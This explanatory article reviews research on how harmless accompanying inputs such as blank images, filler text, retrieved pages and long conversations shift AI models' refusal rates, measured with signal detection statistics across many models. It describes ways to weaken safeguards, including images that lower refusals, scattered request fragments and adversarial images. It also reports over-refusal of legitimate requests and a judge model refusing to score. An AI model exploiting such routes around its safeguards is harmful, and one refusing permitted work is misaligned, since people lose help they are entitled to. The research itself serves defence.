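# Harmless Inputs That Weaken an AI Model's Safeguards

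## What does it mean for a harmless input to weaken a model's safeguards?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually refuse requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers train the models to refuse, and many also run filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The trained refusals and the filters together are the model's safeguards.

Safeguards can fail even when nobody disguises the harmful request. A model can refuse a harmful request written in plain words, then answer the same words when they come with a blank picture or some pages of unrelated text. The request is the part of the input that asks for something, and the accompanying input is the blank picture or unrelated text. The effect does not appear in every model, and in some models the picture leads to more refusals.

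### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, including dangerous text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. To teach it to refuse, they pair harmful requests with polite refusals and mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

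For each example, this kind of training lowers the quantity

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole input, yₜ is the next piece of the answer that the developers want, and π is the probability the model assigns to that piece. Training therefore makes an apology more likely after inputs that resemble the harmful ones in the training set. The formula doesn't specify which part of x is the reason for the apology, so a model can learn to respond to any feature those inputs share. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to this gap. Harmful training queries also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns those as triggers too.

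OpenAI adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a grading model scores the answers and training favours those that score well. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company traditionally taught the models in ChatGPT either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the prompt implied about the user's intent. They show how brittle this boundary can be with two prompts that asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. o3 answered the prompt written in dry engineering language and refused the one with a blunter opening.

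For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward for an answer to r = h × s, where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. An answer with a serious safety violation gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a harmless partial answer that stays general can still get a substantial reward. A model trained this way can give a safe partial answer instead of refusing or fully complying, so a fall in its refusals doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harmful answers.

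Refusal can also work differently in different models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three open models to refuse using three methods: plain examples, examples with written reasoning, and preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both the training method and the architecture changed how the models computed refusal internally. This gives little reason to expect the same blank picture to affect every model in the same way.

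### One sequence for words, pictures and sound

Models process input as tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. According to Google's Gemini documentation page *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words.

Vision-language models, which take images along with text, turn pictures into tokens as well. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual parts for an open family of these models. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, and a small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The language model then processes the visual tokens alongside the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image's vectors go into the model's context "like the embedding of any other token". An embedding is the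 list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model. Qwen2.5-Omni handles sound in a similar way. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how its audio encoder emits one token for each short window of sound, and how text, audio and video all end up in a single sequence.

An image or audio clip can take up far more tokens than the request it accompanies. Gemini uses 258 tokens for a small image and 32 for a second of audio, so a one-minute clip takes up 1,920 tokens, as much as a text of well over a thousand words. A blank image uses as many tokens as a detailed one of the same size. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image of 1024 by 768 pixels to short requests. The image took up 260 tokens in Gemma-3-12B and 3,331 in InternVL3.5-8B. A one-sentence request is perhaps thirty tokens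 long, so the image can take up about ten or a hundred times as much of the sequence as the request does.

A model's context window is the limit on how much it can process at once, including its own answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory". The operator's standing instructions count towards the limit, as do all earlier messages in the conversation, images, documents, and anything the model's tools have returned. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, and one request to those models can include up to 600 images or PDF pages. Much of this material may come from software rather than the user. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a program fetches documents from a collection and adds them to the model's input along with the question.

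Each of these routes into the model is a channel. The model receives a typed question and an attached photograph as one sequence of tokens in its context window, even though they look separate to the user. It can draw on the whole sequence as it writes each part of its answer.

### Where the filters sit

A filter is separate from the main model, unlike trained refusal, which is part of the model itself. A filter is usually a harm classifier, a second model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice. An input filter checks the prompt before the main model processes it, and an output filter checks the finished answer before the user sees it.

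A classifier's exact position in the pipeline matters because it determines what the classifier reads. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied assistants that fetch web pages and tested one version of Llama Guard at several points in the pipeline. In one arrangement, it read only the web page, before the assistant received it. In another, it read the user's request and the page together, and in a third, it read the request and the assistant's answer. A classifier that reads only the page can't see the request, so if the page is harmless, it has nothing to flag. This is the basic reason filters have trouble with this class of inputs.

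Experiments on refusal may test models without filters, as Zhang and colleagues did on their own machines. A commercial service may have a filter that blocks an answer the model did not refuse to give, so a drop in the model's refusals does not always change what the user sees.

### Four conditions

A harmless input weakens a model's safeguards, in the sense that matters here, when all of the following hold:

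1. The accompanying input would pass a fair content review if it arrived alone.
2. The request stands in full in another part of the input.
3. The accompanying input adds nothing that the answer needs.
4. The model refuses the request less often when the two arrive together than when the request arrives alone.

Anyone can check most of this by reading the input, but finding out whether refusal falls takes an experiment. R(q) is the share of a set of requests that the model refuses when they come alone, and R(q + a) is the share it refuses when input a accompanies them. Refusal has fallen if R(q + a) is smaller than R(q) by more than chance would explain.

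A test of whether a harmless input weakens safeguards tells us only about the model tested. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models, keeping the wording of the harmful instruction fixed. They made a similar comparison but counted harmful answers instead of refusals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a harmful answer to 1.3% of the requests when they came alone and to none when a harmless, unrelated image came with them. An attack image, a mosaic that carried parts of the request among distracting pictures, raised the figure to 28.4%, so it was possible for an image to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, with one exception. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 model settings, each a model with its reasoning mode fixed on or off, and found that a blank image made 7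 refuse less and 10 refuse more. It therefore makes little sense to call a picture dangerous without saying for which model.

The conditions are strict because each rules out a simpler explanation. If the attachment contained harmful material, an ordinary filter could catch it. If the request were split into scattered pieces, the model might never have recognised it as harmful. If the document contained the answer, the model might only be copying it. When the conditions are met, the model receives the whole request both times, and only something irrelevant changes.

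### Cases at the edge

An image with harmful text drawn in it does not meet the definition, because the image itself would not pass review. Often the harmful request appears nowhere else. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, includes this case, in which the model's ordinary ability to read text in pictures becomes the weak point. The definition also excludes flowcharts and diagrams from which a model can piece together a harmful request, because the picture contains the request. *COMIC* (2026) lists these as later variations.

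A harmful request split into innocent fragments can pass review because the full request appears nowhere in the input. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests this way, scattered the fragments through long texts and ended with a neutral question. With 64,000 tokens of text, 15 models stayed safe in 40 to 45% of cases on average, compared with 95% when the same amount of text contained the request word for word. A gap this wide suggests a separate weakness, which is that the models can work out a harmful aim and still not treat it as harmful. An instruction can also be split between a picture and text. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), checks on a single type of input do not easily catch intent spread in this way.

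A retrieved document that contains the answer to a request doesn't qualify as a harmless input that weakens safeguards, because it supplies the information the answer needs. If the answer is dangerous, the document would probably also fail a review for harmful content. A page that only warns against the harmful act comes much closer to qualifying. Nawal and colleagues found that such pages could make a model comply with harmful requests more often, and that the harmful details in its answers often came from its training rather than from the page.

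An instruction to play a character who never refuses contains no dangerous facts, and the harmful request may appear openly alongside it. A fair content review would still reject the instruction, because a reviewer who read it alone would see that it tells the model to drop its safeguards. Ordinary role-play as an innkeeper or a detective would pass.

An image optimised to disrupt the model is the hardest case to classify. Somebody calculates changes to the pixels that make the model misbehave, and the result can look like any other photograph. The image looks harmless to a reviewer and adds nothing to the answer, and the request is in the text. But its maker has tuned it to do harm, so a fair review would have to consider how it was made, and by that standard it isn't harmless. Such an image also differs from an ordinary one in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that these attacks need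 more access to the model than a single message gives, and nobody attaches such an image by mistake.

A long ordinary conversation can count as a harmless input that weakens safeguards. Forty messages about recipes and train times would pass review and contribute nothing to a later request for something harmful, but they are still in the context window when that request arrives. Whether they make the model less likely to refuse has to be measured. A conversation that moves step by step towards the harmful subject is different, because its earlier turns begin to contain parts of the request.

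Harmless fine-tuning data is excluded for a less obvious reason. Developers can unintentionally weaken a model's refusal by training it further on harmless examples, a finding that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces to work from 2023. The data would pass review, but it changes the model's weights before any request is made. The request is then sent on its own, so there is no pair of inputs to compare. The two problems may still be related. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, across 138 fine-tuned models, refusal weakened while the harmfulness of a request remained readable in the model's internal state.

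### Attack and accident

None of the four conditions mentions intent, because the input does not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues assume a user who controls only the text of the request and whether an image goes with it. This user has no access to the model's weights, sends each request once and does not adapt to the answer. The image is blank or an everyday photograph. They call this the weakest ability to interfere through an image they could define, and add that an ordinary user does the same thing by attaching an unrelated picture. An attacker who has learned that the picture helps and a person who attached it by mistake send identical tokens if the request, the picture and their order are the same.

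Often the user does not choose the accompanying input. A company's assistant may attach internal documents to every question, and a support agent may always have the same manual in its window. Nawal and colleagues stress that no attacker tampers with anything in their experiments, which use authentic, unmodified web pages. The operator of such an assistant adds material to every user's requests, including the occasional harmful one. An operator who measures refusal on requests without that material is therefore not testing the system as deployed.

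Accidents matter more when the image makes a model stricter. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a safety failure, in which the model refuses a harmful request alone but answers it with the image, from an availability failure, in which it answers a harmless request alone but refuses it with the image. An availability failure does not meet the four conditions, because the model refuses more often, but it appears in the same experiments if they include harmless requests. It affects people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone who asks a legitimate question with an unrelated photograph still attached and is refused. Zhang and colleagues note that an adversary could also deliberately degrade a service this way, without changing the text, by adding images to other people's requests, for instance through a component that attaches media.

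## How can the effect be measured and told apart from other changes?

To catch both kinds of failure, an experimenter needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The experimenter sends each request to the model twice, once alone and once with the accompanying input, and changes nothing else. Models refuse some requests more readily than others, but this paired design keeps those differences out of the result because it compares the model's responses to the same request.

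Zhang and colleagues took both sets from OR-Bench, a public collection of test requests. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about inventing a convincing online persona for a prank. Questions about the weather couldn't show a drop in refusals, because a model doesn't refuse them to begin with. Individual models refused from 3.5% to 87.4% of the risky-sounding requests when these were sent alone, so the refusal rates could rise or fall.

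Models need to be tested on both harmless and adversarial prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts barely predicts how it handles adversarial ones.

Pairing also exposes changes that cancel out in an overall rate. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three open models questions that the attached picture could not answer. Moving a safety instruction from before the question to after it changed the overall refusal rate of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by only 0.8 percentage points, yet 14.8% of the questions switched between an answer and a refusal. To keep track of such switches, Zhang and colleagues count the requests that the model newly refuses with the image (a) and those it newly answers (b), then compute

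log((a + 0.5) / (b + 0.5))

A result of zero means that the switches balance, and a negative one means that the image mostly turned refusals into answers.

### Why a fall in refusals is ambiguous

Suppose a model refuses fewer harmful requests when an image is attached. It may have become less likely to refuse requests of any kind, or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

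Psychologists had the same problem when they tested how well people hear faint tones, and they solved it with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory with two overlapping bell curves. Applied to refusal, the theory gives each request a level of apparent harmfulness. Harmful requests have a higher level on average, but their range overlaps with that of harmless requests. The model refuses any request whose level passes a threshold.

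In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the centres of the two curves are 2 standard deviations apart, and the threshold is 0.5 standard deviations above the centre of the lower curve. A model with these values would refuse 93% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones. Suppose refusals of harmful requests then fall to 69%. If the threshold has moved up to 1.5, refusals of harmless requests will fall to 7%. If the curves have moved closer together instead, refusals of harmless requests can stay at 31%.

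Two numbers separate these explanations. H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a rate into a distance in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Discrimination, d', is the distance between the two curves. The refusal threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them, and a lower c means more refusal. In the example, moving the threshold leaves d' at 2 and raises c from −0.5 to 0.5. Moving the curves closer together halves d' to 1 and also raises c, from −0.5 to 0. To show that only the threshold moved, a study therefore has to check d' as well as c.

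The function z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before they compute a rate.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A developer could in principle correct a shifted threshold by making the model stricter or more lenient overall. That doesn't work if the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the same improvement on harmful requests then comes with more refusals of harmless ones than it did before.

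### Two models and a blank image

Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused about half as many harmful requests when the requests included a blank image. One was a version of the open model LLaVA-1.5 known as the Clean checkpoint, and the other was Pixtral-12B, from the French company Mistral.

| Model and input | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
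| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Pixtral-12B, text only | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Pixtral-12B, blank image | 23.8% | 4.2% | 1.01 | 1.21 |

For LLaVA with text only, z(61.8%) is 0.30 and z(20.9%) is −0.81. Their difference gives a d' of 1.11, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of about 0.25. With the image, the two z values drop to −0.54 and −1.66. Both fall by about 0.85, so d' hardly changes. LLaVA became less likely to refuse both kinds of request but separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. The paired counts are consistent with this. In the harmful set, the model newly answered about 14 requests for every one it newly refused, and in the harmless set it newly answered about 9.

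Pixtral's refusal rate for harmful requests (H) halved, while its rate for harmless ones (F) stayed near 4%. F could have fallen further. If d' had stayed at 1.76 while H fell to 23.8%, F would have dropped to about 0.7%, or 9 refusals among 1,319 requests. The actual rate was 4.2%, or about 55 refusals. Pixtral's c rose too, but the change came almost entirely from the harmful requests, so the image mainly reduced the model's discrimination between harmful and harmless requests.

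### The same measurement applied to system prompts

The method works for any part of the input that an experimenter can change while keeping the request fixed. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used it on system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. A system prompt about safety tells the model how to treat requests, so it gives a useful comparison with inputs that are irrelevant to the request. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Some prompts only named the priority, some set out conditions for applying it, and others also told the model what to do when unsure.

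Across 13 models, c averaged 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and every model shifted in that direction. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, but discrimination (d') rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain. Whether the prompt stressed refusal or answering affected d' less than it affected c, and the direction of the effect on d' varied between models. Discrimination depended far more on the model than on the prompt.

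Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar result from research on juries, where the definition of reasonable doubt changes jurors' willingness to convict rather than their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The blank-image results are also similar, with the threshold moving more than d' in 16 of 22 model settings. Pixtral is an exception to this tendency.

The estimates for individual models are less reliable. Ten open models each answered 850 requests, but Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) only 28 to 30 each to save money. When they repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered, the values of d' changed, but prompts still affected c more than d'.

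### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers can't test this assumption, and a refusal is a yes-or-no answer. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested it on factual questions, using the probability a model assigns to its own answer as a graded measure of confidence. In all three models tested, the curves had clearly different widths, with the narrower curve 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other.

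If the same holds for refusal, d' will change a little whenever the threshold moves. With a ratio of 0.6 and the wider curve for harmful requests, raising the threshold by one unit would raise d' by 0.4 even if the curves stayed in place. A small change in d' alongside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that discrimination changed. Pixtral's result is more reliable, because a model that only raised its threshold would refuse fewer requests in both sets, whatever the widths of the curves. The paired counts are a useful check because they don't depend on the curves.

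The value of c also depends on the requests. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models decide whether to take an action, warns that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels can't be compared across benchmarks, because each has its own mix of examples. A model with a c of 0.5 on OR-Bench may not be as cautious as a model with the same c on another test. The paired design avoids this problem because it only compares values of c measured on the same requests.

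A measured shift can also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues turned off random sampling, but repeated runs still gave slightly different answers. The shift in c changed between runs by 0.05 or less in 14 of the 15 settings they compared and by 0.08 in the other, so a shift of less than 0.1 from a single run is hard to trust. Testing many models adds to the risk. At the usual 95% level, about one in 22 tests would look significant by chance even if none of the models had shifted. 16 of their 17 clear shifts remained significant at a stricter level that allows for this.

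### Matching the length

An attached image makes the input longer, and length alone might affect refusal. Researchers can control for this with matched filler, which is neutral text with as many tokens as the image it replaces. If the filler changes refusal as much as the image does, there is no evidence that the effect depends on the input being an image.

For LLaVA-1.5 Clean, the image raised c by 0.84 in a second run and the filler by only 0.09. For Pixtral, the image raised c by 0.30 and the filler lowered it by 0.10. The added length therefore can't account for the effect in either model. For MiMo-VL-7B, another open model, tested with its reasoning mode off, the image raised c by 0.86 and the filler by 0.73, so the effect of the image can't be separated from that of the added length.

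The filler should also be in the same position as the image, because text before a request can have a different effect from text after it. Zhang and colleagues tested the filler in both positions for models that received the image after the request.

Retrieved documents need a different control because they can change the subject of the prompt as well as its length. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) sent harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same subject but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Comparing the random documents with no documents shows the effect of added text alone, and comparing them with the documents on the same subject shows what the subject adds.

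### Rates near 0% and 100%

A model that already refuses nearly every request in a test set has little room to refuse more, so using only that set can hide a large change. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 96.9% to 98.5% on harmful requests, but from 50.3% to 77.6% on harmless ones.

Extreme rates can also exaggerate a change, because z changes steeply when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model goes from refusing 650 of 655 harmful requests to refusing 654, z(H) rises by about 0.44. Four extra refusals near the 50% mark would raise it by less than 0.02. A few borderline verdicts can therefore look like a substantial change in d', so it helps to report the counts alongside it.

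### Disagreement between judges

Reading tens of thousands of answers takes too long, so experimenters usually have another model, called the judge, label them. Judges agree fairly well on whether an answer is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues had two judge models label 85,927 answers, and the labels matched on 95.3% of them. Finer distinctions are harder to label. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge sorted answers into six types, including clarifying questions and safe partial help, and agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 answers.

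Judges agree less about harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three safety classifiers, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree. The three pairs scored 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. On questions about fraud, WildGuard labelled 16.2% of the answers unsafe and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none is about fraud. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged twice as many answers as Llama Guard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice.

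Researchers can check the judges against human labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes an earlier audit that compared safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges' accuracy dropped substantially on ambiguous material and on material that differed in several ways from their usual inputs.

In a paired design, a judge that makes mistakes at the same rates with and without the image will understate a real effect but won't create a false one. If it misses 10% of refusals and mistakes 5% of answers for refusals in both conditions, the experiment will show 85% of the true difference. Mistakes that depend on the accompanying input are worse because they could create a difference where none exists. For example, an answer that opens with a remark about the attached picture may confuse the judge more than a plain answer would. Repeating the analysis with a second judge is only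 a partial check, since two judges can share the same weakness.

The judge may also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, used Claude to score answers to a standard set of questions. Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions whatever the answer was, and this had affected all eight of the project's earlier result files. The paper recommends reporting how often the judge refuses, because otherwise readers won't know that the average covers fewer questions.

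### Filters the experimenter can't see

Many experiments reach a model through a company's servers, and the company may run its own filter. For *Code as a Weapon* (2026), researchers asked several models to classify prompts about malicious software. One model, gpt-oss-120b, returned 131 errors, while harmless prompts sent from the same account during the same period went through. The researchers concluded that the provider had rejected 123 of the harmful prompts before they reached the model.

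Researchers don't all treat such blocks the same way. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counted a prompt blocked by Microsoft's Azure filter as a refusal by OpenAI's o4-mini, even though the model never received it. GPT-5 makes classification harder because it sometimes refused in words and sometimes returned a safety error code that OpenAI's documentation did not list, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

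Suppose a filter blocks a harmful request sent alone but lets it through when harmless text surrounds it. If the experimenter counts blocks as refusals, the model will seem to refuse less, although its own behaviour may not have changed. The service as a whole has still become less safe, so the result matters, but it concerns the filter. Discarding blocked requests as errors removes the most openly harmful requests from the set. Recording blocks separately avoids both mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, whose models ran without filters, make no claims about commercial services.

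### Refusals caused by confusion

A model may decline because it can't answer or because it thinks it shouldn't, and *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals by this distinction. An irrelevant attachment can easily cause the first kind. A model that receives a blank picture with a question may reply that the picture shows nothing, and many scoring schemes would count that as a refusal. The formulas can't distinguish this confusion from a stricter threshold, because both can raise refusals on harmful and harmless requests together.

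A model's confusion can also hide a loss of safety refusals. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about a method of causing fatal car accidents, it replied that helping would be inappropriate and unsafe. When they added random documents about gardening to the same question, it replied that the documents didn't contain the information. Both replies are refusals, so the refusal rate stays the same, but only the first gives safety as the reason.

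Telling the two apart requires labelling the reason for each refusal. Suresh and colleagues used separate labels for refusals that cite missing evidence, cite safety or give no clear reason. Searching for typical phrases takes less work. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 35 phrases for safety refusals and 52 for replies that express a lack of knowledge. The safety list includes "I'm sorry". Phi-4 also began its reply about the gardening documents with that phrase, so a phrase search could put the reply in the wrong group.

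### Answers that are not refusals

Phi-4 responded to a question about how to intercept network traffic with a warning that doing so without permission is illegal, followed by an explanation of how to protect a network. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a relatively high number of answers like this, which were neither refusals nor harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions and safe partial help as non-refusals, so a model that moved from flat refusals to safe advice would appear less strict by their measure.

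Zhang and colleagues did not grade the content of the answers, and they describe the fall in refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker gains. Measuring the actual gain requires judging whether each answer is harmful, and judges disagree about that. These judgments can also understate the gain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found answers that correctly supplied the harmful information but still passed the safety classifiers, in some cases because the model had added that the material was for educational purposes only.

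## Can an unrelated image or sound change what a model refuses?

An unrelated image changes how readily many open models refuse requests, making some more lenient and others stricter. There is less evidence on sound, and most of it comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. There is also little evidence on how images or sound affect hosted models, which run on a company's own servers.

### Early vision-language models

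Early studies mostly reported that images weakened refusal, and they tested only harmful requests. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with a related model, ShareGPT4V. All three combine an image encoder with Vicuna, an open language model. The main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it.

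The models received each request in five forms: with its original picture, with a blank image, with a noisy version of the picture, with a written caption instead of the picture, and with no picture or caption. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Original picture | Blank image | Noisy picture | Caption | Request alone |
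|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

All three models gave far more unsafe answers with an image of any kind than without one. The image's content mattered much less, and the larger LLaVA model gave the most unsafe answers with the blank image of the three tested. A caption describing the same scene as the picture added only a few unsafe answers, so the picture's subject can't explain most of the effect.

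The gap was smaller on a second set of 330 prompts, which people had written to get around a model's safeguards. The smaller LLaVA model gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of these prompts without an image and 23.9% with a blank image. These prompts isolate the effect of the image less well because their text already contains an attack.

Liu and colleagues also tested LLaVA models given extra safety training with VLGuard, a set of examples that includes images. In one such version of the 7B model, the rate of unsafe answers with a blank image fell from 56.9% to zero. Training could therefore remove the weakness from a model that accepts images.

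Tests that use only harmful requests can't show whether such training also makes a model refuse harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues later tested the Mixed checkpoint, a LLaVA-1.5 model with the same kind of VLGuard training. It refused 56.8% of harmless but risky-sounding requests when they came alone and 71.9% when a blank image came with them. They also cite Ding and colleagues, who found that a white image raised refusals after VLGuard training. A blank image had the opposite effect on the Clean checkpoint of the same model, whose refusals of harmful requests fell by half. The two checkpoints share an architecture but differ in their training, so training can determine whether a blank image raises or lowers refusals, as well as by how much.

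### A blank image in 17 open models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this effect. They tested 17 open models from nine families, and ran five of the models with the reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. Each model received the 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests with and without a white image. No request mentioned an image.

The blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold, c, in 17 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 more lenient. In the table, a negative change in c means the model refused more.

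| Setting | Harmless refused, alone → blank image (%) | Harmful refused, alone → blank image (%) | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8 → 23.0 | 71.0 → 89.2 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0 → 74.1 | 90.1 → 96.8 | −0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.6 | 76.9 → 92.5 | −0.69 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 8.6 → 28.6 | 72.5 → 86.1 | −0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 → 77.6 | 96.9 → 98.5 | −0.52 |
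| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 56.8 → 71.9 | 87.2 → 95.4 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 46.9 → 61.3 | 94.0 → 97.6 | −0.38 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | 3.5 → 6.2 | 76.8 → 77.4 | −0.15 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 63.5 → 67.0 | 90.1 → 92.5 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 40.6 → 42.5 | 97.1 → 97.9 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9 → 45.3 | 92.7 → 91.6 | not clear |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning off | 19.9 → 19.5 | 79.8 → 77.1 | not clear |
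| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 57.6 → 52.2 | 95.8 → 95.3 | not clear |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 87.4 → 83.9 | 99.2 → 99.1 | not clear |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4 → 71.1 | 98.6 → 98.9 | not clear |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | 31.5 → 27.8 | 95.4 → 89.6 | +0.26 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 → 4.2 | 48.2 → 23.8 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 → 27.8 | 97.5 → 93.4 | +0.54 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 12.9 → 2.4 | 77.1 → 60.7 | +0.64 |
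| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 43.6 → 20.2 | 93.9 → 69.6 | +0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 20.9 → 4.8 | 61.8 → 29.3 | +0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9 → 3.0 | 90.7 → 71.0 | +0.95 |

The image usually changed how strict a model was overall. The largest rise in refusals was in Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused 34.1 percentage points more of the harmless requests. The largest fall was in LLaVA-1.5 Clean, which refused 32.5 points fewer of the harmful ones. In 14 settings the image clearly changed the refusal rates for both kinds of request, and the two rates always moved in the same direction. The models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, measured by d', showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

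The same blank image can have opposite effects on closely related models. Qwen3-VL-8B comes in an Instruct edition, which answers directly, and a Thinking edition, which reasons in writing first. Given text alone, each refused about half of the harmless requests. With the blank image added, the refusal rate rose to 77.6% in the Instruct edition and fell to 27.8% in the Thinking edition. An operator who switches editions could therefore reverse the image's effect without seeing any difference in a text-only test.

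However, reasoning made InternVL3.5-8B stricter with the image instead of more lenient. MiMo-VL-7B became more lenient with the image both with and without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what determines whether a model becomes stricter or more lenient.

Larger models may be less sensitive. In all three models with at least 27 billion parameters, c shifted by 0.13 or less, and within the Qwen3-VL Instruct series the shift fell from 0.73 at 2 billion parameters to 0.09 at 32 billion. But the decline wasn't steady, since the 4B model shifted less than the 8B one, and three large models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training. A small or unclear change in c can also hide a change in one of the two refusal rates. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B's refusals of harmless requests clearly fell, from 81.4% to 71.1%, while its refusals of harmful requests stayed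 near 99%.

A second judge model gave similar results. Its scores showed clear shifts in 18 settings. Sixteen of these were also clear under the first judge, and the direction of each shift was the same under both judges.

### Photographs, size and number

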